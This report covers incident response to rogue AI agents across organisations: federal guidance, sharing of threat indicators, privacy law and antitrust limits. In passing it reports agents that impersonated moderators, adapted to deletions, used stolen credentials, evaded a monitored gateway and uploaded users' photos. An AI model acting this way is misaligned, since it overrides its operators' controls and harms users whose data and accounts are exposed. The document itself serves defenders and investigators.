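*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the most detailed federal advice on incidents with rogue agents. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It sets out ten practices in five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report). The right-hand column below lists what a service outside the developer might gain from each practice.

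| Practice | Possible benefit to an outside service |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | A monitored gateway leaves a record of where agents connected |
| 2. Organisational readiness | Someone is ready to receive its report |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | The developer may notice first and get in touch |
| 4. Testing and securing the monitors | The developer misses fewer signs of trouble |
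| 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | There are logs to compare with its own |
| 6. Mitigating and shutting down activity | The agent stops at the source |
| 7. Checking containment before restarting | The agent is less likely to return |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | It learns what the developer knows |
| 9. Notifying government | An authority can compare the case with others |
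| 10. Sharing information publicly | Services that nobody has identified can search their logs |

None of the ten practices specifically addresses detecting an agent across several organisations. The closest is a short item under the second practice, which recommends that developers create channels for receiving incident reports and information from affected third parties. These channels could help a great deal if developers publish the address and monitor it at weekends, since the Hugging Face intrusion was busiest on a Saturday.

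Some of the technical advice has side effects for investigators. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, to prevent unauthorised coordination between agents. This helps containment, but machines and perhaps addresses disappear after one run, which makes activity harder to trace. The agencies also recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which helps investigators. If all of a developer's test agents reach the internet through one gateway, a victim's log contains an address that the developer will recognise, and the developer has a matching record. If an agent gets around the gateway, investigators have neither the recognisable address nor the matching record.

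The agencies' definition of an incident could confuse an outside service. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that the operator ordered or that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent to read. The forum cannot tell from a post on its site which of these happened, so it should report what the agent did and leave the classification to the operator. The NSA (2026) press release describes such incidents as having real-world impacts, but the guidance includes ones that affect no external party and defines near-misses separately.

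Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a fair complaint about a document written mainly for developers. The reporting stage covers affected parties, the government and the public, but the guidance does not require developers to do anything, and they can only coordinate with the victims they know about.

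### Police and the public

Unlike any other recipient, the police can require a company to hand over records through legal process, and in the United States they can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. If the company is abroad, police in countries that belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can use a 24-hour network of contacts. But many agent incidents will involve no crime, because the operator meant no harm, and others will cause too little damage for an overworked police unit to take on. Police involvement is most valuable when someone has stolen credentials or money, or when a company that probably holds the answer refuses to cooperate.

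A public announcement reaches services that the responder would never have thought to contact, as the volunteer searches that followed the German wiki report showed. Publication worked well in that case partly because the main activity was already over. During a live incident, the agent itself can read the announcement. The wiki's agents adapted to the moderator's deletions, so responders can reasonably expect an agent to change a file name once it reads that people are searching for it.

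Some AI developers have begun to publish reports of incidents. Campus Technology describes a framework that OpenAI issued on 16 September for reporting misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised actions, even when no harm resulted. OpenAI cautions that individual reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. A report helps another service search its logs only if it includes dates and specific traces. If a service finds no report of its own incident, the developer may still have been involved.

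### How well sharing has worked

Researchers have measured threat-intelligence sharing for years, mostly in connection with human attackers, with discouraging results. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap between them, or with four large free feeds. For 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the measure. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

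Low overlap can be a reason to share, since each party evidently sees something the others don't, but it also makes linking harder. Two services usually discover a connection through a trace that both hold, and two organisations can watch the same attacker for months and collect almost entirely different traces. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the agent wasn't there. The delays reported by Lekssays and colleagues suggest that the feeds are also too slow for an agent that finishes in an afternoon.

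A larger sharing community isn't necessarily more useful. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition attracted more than 4,000 volunteers in 2020 to share information about scams and attacks that exploited the pandemic. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues followed it in *Helping Hands* (2022) and found that it mostly collected information already available from industry sources. Volunteers' own submissions often failed to reach the shared blocklist because an automatic check first looked for confirmation from existing security tools. The check kept false alarms low, but it also filtered out the new information that volunteers were well placed to provide.

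The coalition was more valuable on its own subject, COVID-19. Existing systems already included 58.4% of the web domains on the whole blocklist when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A sharing group for agents should expect the same. No security tool will recognise a file name that an agent invented an hour ago, so a group that requires such recognition before accepting an indicator will reject its best ones. It would do better to let a person approve these traces quickly, label them as unconfirmed and withdraw them if they turn out to be harmless.

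A weakness of government exchanges is that they depend on a few large contributors. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through CISA's free Automated Indicator Sharing service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

These studies measured large feeds of indicators, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when one responder sends another a specific question. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match in a single exchange once each knew what to ask. The evidence favours trying direct contact first and using the wider channels to find services that nobody has thought of.

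### The first 24 hours

The sequence below is for the forum in the invented case. It assumes that the forum has already saved its logs and removed the post. The forum should also warn its members straight away not to run the script, without waiting for an investigation into who is responsible.

| Time since discovery | Whom to tell | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Paste site and code host | File name, link, exact times, and a request to preserve records before removing anything |
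| 1 to 4 hours | Suspected model provider, or several | The same traces, the reason for suspecting an AI agent, and a request to preserve logs |
| 4 to 8 hours | An ISAC, directly or through a member | The file name as an indicator, with a sharing label and an expiry date |
| 8 to 24 hours | National response team; police if there are signs of a crime | The traces, a short timeline, and a list of everyone already contacted |
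| At 24 hours | Perhaps the public | Only what other sites need for a search |

The order of contact should change with the facts of the incident. A service that finds a stolen credential should first tell the company that issued it. Legal deadlines apply regardless of the order in the table, and a service that believes lives are at risk should call the emergency services and its national team at once.

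The most common reason a warning fails is that nobody reads the inbox it was sent to. A message sent to a general support address at the weekend may go unread until Monday while the agent keeps operating. The sender should ask for an acknowledgement within an hour and, if none comes, try another route, such as a phone call, the hosting company or a personal contact. Sending a test message to the most likely recipients once or twice a year would reveal dead addresses before an incident.

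Reports also fail when they contain nothing the recipient can search for. A code host can't look anything up from "An AI agent is attacking our forum", and it may mistype a file name that it has to copy from a screenshot. The sender should paste each trace as plain text, say where it saw the trace and give times in UTC. A yes-or-no question also helps, such as whether anyone saved a file called tallowmere-fix.sh on 3 November.

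Posting publicly too early is the hardest mistake to undo. Once the file name is out, curious readers will search for it, pranksters may upload copies, and the agent or its operator may delete the originals. If the forum has to publish early to protect people, it can withhold one distinctive detail, such as a mistake in the script's comments, and record exactly when the post went live. A service that later reports a match can show that it saw the original by describing the withheld detail or producing a log entry from before the announcement.

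## What privacy law allows services to share

Records of an AI agent's activity often contain people's personal data, even though the agent itself has no privacy rights. The agent may log in with a stolen password, connect through its operator's home computer, or carry somebody's files from one service to another. Privacy law rarely forbids a responder from sharing such records during a security incident, but it limits what the responder can send and who can receive it.

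On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had put ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that the agents used links that were not publicly accessible, and that most of the images had since been taken down. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data, and the images had passed through a filter meant to unlink them from their owners. That filter would not make a photo anonymous if it showed a recognisable face. OpenAI did not say whether the images showed real people, and it is unclear whether the figure of 53 refers to images or users. A service that finds such an upload should treat it as somebody's personal data until it knows otherwise.

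### European Union: when a trace is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, so a service first has to decide whether a trace meets that definition. If it does, the service needs a legal ground for sharing it, must share no more than necessary, and must share it only for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for. The service must also meet extra conditions before sending it outside Europe.

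A person can be identifiable without a name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, people are identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. An IP address can be enough, as can a combination of browser, operating system and screen size. Whether an agent's fingerprint identifies a person depends on what it singles out. Thousands of customers may share the handshake code of one agent product, so the code alone identifies nobody, but a fingerprint of the operator's own laptop probably identifies someone.

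Services often hope to avoid the GDPR by replacing account names with codes, which is called pseudonymisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a random code in place of each author's name. Several authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

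In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, and that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. The Single Resolution Board had given Deloitte coded comments, which might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not tell who wrote them. The board still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

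Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) explains in *Between Nuance and Caution* that a recipient benefits from this ruling only if it cannot reverse the coding or identify people by other methods, such as cross-checking against data it already has. The second condition is hard to meet here, because a service that receives coded account names uses them to find the same user in its own records. If the forum in the invented case matches a code to one of its members, it holds personal data about that member. The EDPB gives a close parallel in which several websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices. The company never learns a name, but it uses the codes to tell visitors apart, so the codes are personal data for the company as well as the websites.

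Coding is still worth doing, because it limits the damage if the list leaks. Cryptographic methods of comparing records can reduce the exposure further.

Removing names from a detailed log may not be enough to make it anonymous. In February 2026, France's highest administrative court agreed with the national regulator that two health databases held personal data, even though they identified patients only by codes. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the records included ages, prescriptions, dates and sometimes exact times, and that the regulator found an ordinary spreadsheet was enough to single people out. A forum's log with exact times and an unusual sequence of pages could also count as personal data.

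The definition may change, though probably not soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states wanted to keep the existing wording and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### Legal ground, necessity and purpose

The usual legal ground for sharing security data is "legitimate interests", in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The service must be pursuing a real interest, its own or someone else's, and must weigh it against the interests of the people the data is about. Recital 49, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, recognises network security as such an interest when the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The text in VeraSafe's *Recital 49 Network and information security as overriding legitimate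 interest* covers accidental events as well as malicious ones. A company whose systems fail under requests from a misconfigured agent can therefore rely on the recital without showing that anyone meant harm.

The NIS2 directive encourages sharing more directly. Article 29, which Lawplayer's *Cybersecurity information-sharing arrangements* (2022) reproduces, requires member states to ensure that organisations under the directive can voluntarily exchange information about threats and near misses. It also covers outside organisations "where relevant", which could include a volunteer wiki. Organisations that NIS2 regulates must tell their national authority when they join a sharing arrangement, as *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022) sets out. Article 29 doesn't override the GDPR, so a service still has to justify each piece of personal data it sends. According to a recital in Hannes Snellman's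 *Chapter VI*, a law firm's guide to the directive, sharing arrangements should follow EU data protection and competition law.

The necessity test suits the way investigators link agents, because the best traces often aren't about people. *NISD2* (Cormack, 2021) cites a finding by the MISP sharing platform that defenders get more use from information about attacks than from information about victims. For example, a code host checking whether it has seen a script needs the file name and hash, not a list of the forum members who downloaded it.

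The recipient must also use the data only for the purpose for which it was shared. It can use a shared address to search its logs and protect its users, but it can't add the address to a marketing profile. It normally has to inform the person within a month that it has their data. Some lawyers worried that this would mean warning attackers, but Cormack points to an exemption for cases where notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The exemption is a weak justification for never telling an innocent person whose account the agent hijacked.

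Sending personal data outside Europe is the most awkward step. It is simplest if the European Commission has decided that the recipient's country, or a scheme the recipient belongs to, protects data adequately. Otherwise the two sides can sign standard contract terms, which take time and are a burden for volunteers. Cormack shows that the GDPR's exception for compelling legitimate interests fits threat sharing badly, because it covers only the sender's own interests, whereas a warning mostly helps others, and because it rules out repeated transfers. A German forum that needs an answer from an American code host within an hour should start with the file name and hash, which are unlikely to be personal data, and send the rest only if the first search finds something.

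### United States: the contents of messages

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, although some states have their own privacy laws. The main federal limit on what online services can share is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to companies that offer communication or storage services to the public. The act treats the contents of users' communications differently from other records, such as account names, addresses and login times.

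A provider can generally give those other records to a private company without a court order, but not to a government body. It cannot voluntarily disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. The most relevant ones are:

- The sender or a recipient consents.
- The provider needs to disclose the contents to protect its own rights or property.
- The provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and tells the government.
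- The provider came across the contents by accident, they appear to concern a crime, and it tells the police.

The exception for rights and property may allow the forum to send a private message to its security contractor while it stops an attack on itself. It is much less clear that the forum could send the same message to the code host only to help the code host. The forum can more easily ask members who received private messages from the agent to forward them, because the Act restricts the provider and not its users.

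Public posts are less of a problem. In a 2018 case involving Facebook, the California Supreme Court held that a user who makes a post public has consented to its disclosure. The German wiki could therefore have sent any of its pages to another site. Private repositories and direct messages are harder cases. It is also unsettled who counts as the sender of a message that an agent wrote from a stolen account, so a provider shouldn't rely on the operator's consent alone.

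### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) removes many of these obstacles while it is in force. It allows private organisations to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This phrase overrides the Stored Communications Act, among other laws.

An indicator under the Act is information necessary to describe or identify one of the following:

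- Malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a system for weaknesses
- A way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- A vulnerability itself
- A way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attack
- Malicious remote control of a system
- The harm an incident caused, including a description of stolen data
- Any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits its disclosure

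The file name in the invented case fits this definition well, because the forum post was an attempt to get users to run unknown code. The last item is weaker than the rest because it excludes anything another law forbids, so a service that relies on it still has to obey the Stored Communications Act.

Before sharing an indicator, a service must remove, by hand or with software, any information that it knows to be about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. This duty is lighter than the GDPR's. The service can keep an attacker's address because it relates to the threat, and it doesn't breach the duty if it misses a name it didn't know was there.

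A private organisation that follows these rules has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing. To keep that defence when sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so an email straight to an investigator may not qualify. The defence doesn't cover what a recipient does with the information. If a code host deletes an innocent customer's project because of a bad indicator, the customer can still sue over the deletion. The defence also doesn't protect against action by European regulators. A separate provision exempts some sharing between competitors from antitrust law.

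The Act has always been temporary. It first expired in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts that lapse and one more, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) puts the number at "a handful". The latest extension, which EconoTimes identifies as Public Law 119-103 of 2 September, runs to 11 December 2026. On 8 December, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again, but Congress had not passed it when Matishak wrote.

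Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Matishak describes Paul as the outgoing chair, so the deadlock may ease in 2027.

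If the Act lapses again, services can still share whatever other laws allow, and anything they shared before the lapse stays protected. But the Act would no longer protect new sharing or override the Stored Communications Act. A service should record the date of each disclosure and check the Act's status before sending the contents of communications or writing to the government. It should also ask its lawyers now what it would do during a lapse, because getting an answer may take longer than an agent needs to finish its work.

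### An agent with no hostile intent

The 2015 Act covers indicators of a "cybersecurity threat", which it defines as an action on or through an information system that "may result in an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. Congress had human attackers in mind, but the definition does not mention motive. It excludes an action that *solely* violates a consumer term of service.

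The July intrusion clearly meets this test. The agents used other people's credentials and entered systems without permission, and it makes no difference that OpenAI never told them to attack Hugging Face. The misconfigured price-monitoring agent is probably covered too if it sends so many requests that a company's site stops working, because that harms availability. A lawyer could argue that an "effort" to harm a system implies a purpose, and that the agent was only trying to read prices. There is little case law on this, but the words "may result in" favour the broader reading, and a victim usually can't know the purpose when it has to decide whether to share.

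The German wiki is a harder case. Even in its busiest week, it received only about one edit every 47 seconds, which an ordinary server can handle. The wiki let visitors edit its pages, and the agents mostly added pages of their own. If they only posted unwanted material, their behaviour looks like a breach of the site's rules, which the Act excludes. The moderator would have a better argument if the agents had overwritten other people's articles, since that would damage the integrity of the site's information. Impersonating moderators also helps the argument, though it is doubtful whether a volunteer's habit of deleting spam counts as a security control.

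Falling outside the Act would make little practical difference to the wiki, because its pages were public and other law already lets it give visitors' addresses to private companies. It would matter more to a cloud provider that finds an agent's plans in a customer's private storage. If the agent has broken only the provider's terms, the provider cannot use the Act to share those plans and needs an exception in the Stored Communications Act instead. European law is easier to apply here because Recital 49 covers accidents.

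### Ten fields from one incident log

Suppose the forum in the invented case also finds in its log that the agent later took over a real member's account, sent private messages from it, and uploaded a photo to an outside image host. The log contains an access token the agent stole from another company. The forum wants the code host to search for the same agent. In the table, we assume that the forum and the code host are private organisations in the same jurisdiction and that the 2015 Act is in force.

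| Field | What to do | Reason in the EU | Reason in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script's file name | Share freely | Does not relate to a person | Describes the attack, so it is an indicator |
| Script's hash | Share freely | Identifies a file with nobody's data in it | Also an indicator |
| TLS handshake code | Share freely | Thousands of people share it | A record, not the contents of a message |
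| Public forum post | Share after removing members' names and replies | The rest of the thread is other people's data | The author made it public, but members' names are unrelated to the threat |
| Network address and times | Share after cutting the log to the minutes the agent used it | Personal data, but necessary for the search | Directly related to the threat |
| Name of the hijacked account | Share after replacing it with a code | Identifies an innocent member | The victim's name is rarely needed to describe the threat |
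| Stolen access token | Mask it, and send the full token only to its issuer | Only the issuer needs it, to cancel it | Part of the harm, but others need only a description |
| Photo | Send only the link, and only to the image host | May show a person, and the host can remove it without a copy | What the photo shows is unrelated to the threat |
| Private messages | Share only under legal process | Other people's correspondence, and more than a search needs | Contents that the Stored Communications Act protects |
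| Member's legal name and payment details | Share only under legal process | Not necessary to find the agent elsewhere | Unrelated to the threat, and the government normally needs legal process |

The third category is a cautious default. American law would not always stop the forum from giving a member's payment details to a private company, but the code host can't use them to find the agent, so the forum has no good reason to send them. If a message contains an urgent threat to someone's life, the forum should use the emergency exception straight away.

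The IP address needs the most thought. It leads to a company if the agent was using a rented cloud machine, which poses little risk to any individual, but to a victim if the agent was using the hijacked member's home computer. The forum often can't tell which machine the agent used, so it should mark the address as possibly belonging to a victim and ask the recipient to search for it but not block it.

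If the 2015 Act lapsed, most of these decisions would stand, because they rely on public information or on records that a provider can already give to a private company. Sharing with the government would change the most, because the forum would need another exception or a legal order before it could disclose the address or the account name.

### The case against a shared list of suspects

Civil-liberties groups opposed the 2015 Act, largely because it gave companies legal protection when they passed information about their users to the government. Agencies can use this information to investigate some offences beyond computer attacks, including identity fraud and theft of trade secrets. The same worry applies to services that look for agents. If hundreds of them exchange addresses, account codes and device fingerprints every day, they will have built a register of people's activity across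 the internet, even if nobody intended to.

People affected by a mistake would struggle to discover it. If the forum reports the member's account that the agent took over, and a code host and two cloud companies suspend the matching accounts, the member receives three notices about "suspicious activity" from companies that won't explain it. These companies can't easily reverse the original judgement because they didn't make it. Replacing the member's name with a code wouldn't help, because the companies used the code to find the accounts. An indicator with no end date could cause the same trouble years later.

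Security teams reply that they can share much less than this. They can send only narrow fields, delete them soon after the incident, and keep an audit log of who searched for what. The case for narrow fields is convincing because file names and invented strings usually identify a particular agent better than personal data does. A group that accepts only such traces by default, and requires a written reason for an address or account code, would lose little useful evidence. Short retention is harder to justify because old traces sometimes matter. Volunteers recognised the German wiki posts three months after they appeared. A reasonable compromise is for each service to keep its own logs for as long as the law allows, while recipients delete other services' personal data within about a month unless a search has found a match.

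Recipients also have to protect the data. Stalla-Bourdillon describes a February 2026 ruling by the UK Court of Appeal about a retailer that had millions of card numbers stolen, most without names. The court held that the retailer's duty to secure the numbers did not depend on whether the thieves could identify the cardholders. A list of coded accounts deserves similar care.

An audit log reveals misuse only if someone independent reads it, and it doesn't give the suspended member a way to complain. European law lets people ask what a company holds about them, have errors corrected and object to the processing, with some exceptions for investigations. The 2015 Act gives them no comparable rights against private companies. A sharing group can fill much of this gap with rules that name a contact for complaints, require a sender who made a mistake to notify every recipient, and forbid companies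 in the group to suspend anyone on a shared indicator alone. Under those rules, the member in the example would have had one place to complain, and the other companies would have checked their own records before acting.

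## What antitrust law allows competitors to share

A shared list of suspects can also harm a company if its competitors keep the list and its agents end up on it. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, limits what competitors may tell one another and agree on. It hardly affects the invented case, because a forum, a paste site and a code host don't compete. It matters more when two cloud providers compare logs, or when several online shops warn each other about the same shopping agent.

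One worry about such exchanges is that the data will help rivals stop competing. A cloud provider's traffic log shows who its customers are and how heavily they use it. A rival that saw the log every day could estimate the provider's spare capacity and work out how low its own prices needed to be. The other worry is that a group of companies will use a shared blocklist to shut out a rival.

The antitrust concerns are greater with agents than with ordinary malware. Security companies that list malware don't sell it, but Microsoft owns the code host GitHub and also sells coding agents, and Google and Amazon sell both cloud services and agents. These companies would be reporting on their competitors' products, using logs that also show how popular those products are.

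### United States: the rule of reason and the 2014 statement

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing, but they normally judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs its harm to competition against its benefits. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the main factors in judging an exchange. An exchange is riskiest when a few large sellers share current, detailed figures about prices or customers.

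In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike prices, output or business plans, according to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. The agencies also warned companies not to use sharing as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets, as the National Law Review notes.

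The statement describes how two agencies intended to use their discretion, and it doesn't bind a court. In a letter that October, the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a planned platform for companies to exchange reports of cyber incidents.

### The exemption in the 2015 Act

The 2015 Act gives firmer protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private organisations do not violate antitrust law when they "exchange or provide a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects or stops a threat. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so two cloud providers could exchange an agent's addresses and also trace it together.

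The exemption has several limits:

- The companies must share the information or give the help in order to deal with a cybersecurity threat.
- The Act's exclusion for breaches of consumer terms of service applies here too.
- A separate section of the Act, 1507(e), rules out price fixing, market division, monopolisation and boycotts. It also rules out exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

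The reference to customer lists affects what providers can share from their logs. A provider that tells a rival which account an agent used is sharing an indicator, but one that sends every account active that afternoon may be sharing a customer list. If the Act lapses in December, companies would have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, under which sharing a file name or a hash would still carry very little antitrust risk.

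### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Companies have less official guidance now than they had in 2022. The agencies withdrew their healthcare policy statements, which included "safety zones" for some information sharing, and then their general guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors (DLA Piper, 2026). The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but it relies partly on those guidelines.

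In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and listed information and data sharing as a possible topic. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for sharing on AI safety and cybersecurity. State attorneys general, who can bring antitrust cases themselves, rejected fixed safe harbours for information sharing and wanted the agencies to assess each arrangement as a whole, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. The comment period closed in April, and the agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines since.

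A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted these letters on 8 July 2026 after a five-year break. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) reports that replies used to take three to six months and may now take longer because of staff shortages. A letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position if the facts change. It appears not to have issued a letter on cooperation between AI companies yet. The process is too slow to help during an incident, but a sharing group could reasonably request a letter when it draws up its rules.

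### European Union: Article 101 and the 2023 guidelines

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) explain how this applies to information sharing. Some exchanges, such as telling a competitor about future prices, are unlawful regardless of their effect. For others, the Commission considers how concentrated the market is, how recent and detailed the data are, how often they are exchanged, and whether they are secret.

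A single exchange can break antitrust law, and the law presumes that a company that accepts a rival's sensitive data will use it. A responder who asks for one address and receives a competitor's full customer log should therefore refuse it in writing and avoid reading it.

An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it produces benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Sharing raw logs would often fail the necessity condition, because a few indicators can usually serve the same purpose.

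The closest precedent is a 2006 Court of Justice judgment about a Spanish register that let lenders check a borrower's credit history. The court held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another through it, and all lenders can join on equal terms. A register of suspect agents is similar, but the first condition is harder to meet because a few companies dominate cloud computing. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption, even for sharing under NIS2.

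### The shared blocklist

A service that receives an indicator can decide for itself how to respond. If competitors instead agree to block everything on a list that includes a rival's product, they may have organised a boycott. The 2015 exemption would not cover that agreement, even if it covered the exchange of the list.

Since a 1985 Supreme Court case, American courts have usually treated a boycott as automatically illegal only when the group has market power or controls something the excluded company needs. Three cloud providers that host most online shops would be in real danger if they jointly blocked an agent, but a dozen volunteer wikis that did the same probably would not. European law normally treats a collective boycott as a restriction of competition without requiring proof of its effects.

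Competitors who act together may break antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who refused to supply shops that stocked copies of their designs. The manufacturers argued that copying was wrong, but the court held that this did not entitle them to organise a boycott.

Email providers have used shared lists of spam sources for decades. The publishers of these lists generally don't sell email services, and each provider chooses which lists to use and how. A blocklist for AI agents carries more antitrust risk if the companies that write it also sell agents.

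The security company Enigma Software accused its rival Malwarebytes of labelling Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted to take its customers. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a law protecting companies that filter objectionable material does not protect one that blocks a rival for anticompetitive reasons. A company whose agent appears on a blocklist would make much the same complaint as Enigma, although this was not an antitrust ruling.

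### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how hard it can be to separate security from commerce. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for users. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf and dated 31 October 2025, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of covertly entering Amazon's store. Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

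Amazon also had a commercial complaint. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon argued Perplexity's Comet made shopping worse and interfered with the tailored experience Amazon offers customers. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying. Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon told the court its own shopping agent was different from Perplexity's.

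A district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. An agent that connects from its maker's servers might get a different result. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. The judges considered the public interest too, and wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

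The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The lawsuit was still under way in late September.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

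Amazon's complaint about credentials would concern any security team if it is correct, while its complaint about personalisation protects the way it sells. Its complaint that Comet does not identify itself involves both security and competition, because a site needs to know who is visiting to investigate an incident but can use the same information to exclude a competitor. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet.

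Amazon acted alone, so this was not a boycott, though a dominant company can still break monopolisation law by itself. Suppose Amazon and four other large shops had put Comet on a shared blocklist. They could not safely rely on the 2015 exemption if Comet had only broken their terms of service, and Perplexity would point out that any shop with its own shopping agent competes with Comet. The shops would have a better defence if they had listed the specific sessions that misused credentials, published their rule, and applied it to their own agents too.

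### Two designs compared

The table compares two invented sharing schemes. In the first, the five largest platforms pool their raw traffic logs, and all five block any agent that three of them flag. In the second, an independent body passes on indicators from particular incidents, and each member decides for itself whether to block.

| | Pool of raw logs | Neutral body with indicators |
|---|---|---|
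| What members send | All traffic, every day | File names, hashes, and addresses with times, from one incident |
| What a rival can learn | Customers, demand and spare capacity | That some member had an incident |
| Who can join | The five founders | Any service that meets published conditions |
| Who decides to block | The group, by vote | Each member, after checking its own records |
| What a flagged company can do | Ask its competitors to reconsider | Appeal to the body, which sells no agents |
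| The 2015 exemption | Doubtful for most of the data, and unavailable for a boycott | Covers most exchanges about a real threat |
| Article 101 | High risk | Low risk |
| Value to investigators | Can find links nobody thought to search for | Finds only what a member has described |

The last row is the best argument for the pool. An analyst with everyone's logs could notice that an unknown agent had visited three clouds in the same order, while the neutral body must wait for a report. The neutral body could gain some of this ability by collecting short log extracts during a serious incident and letting only its own analysts see them.

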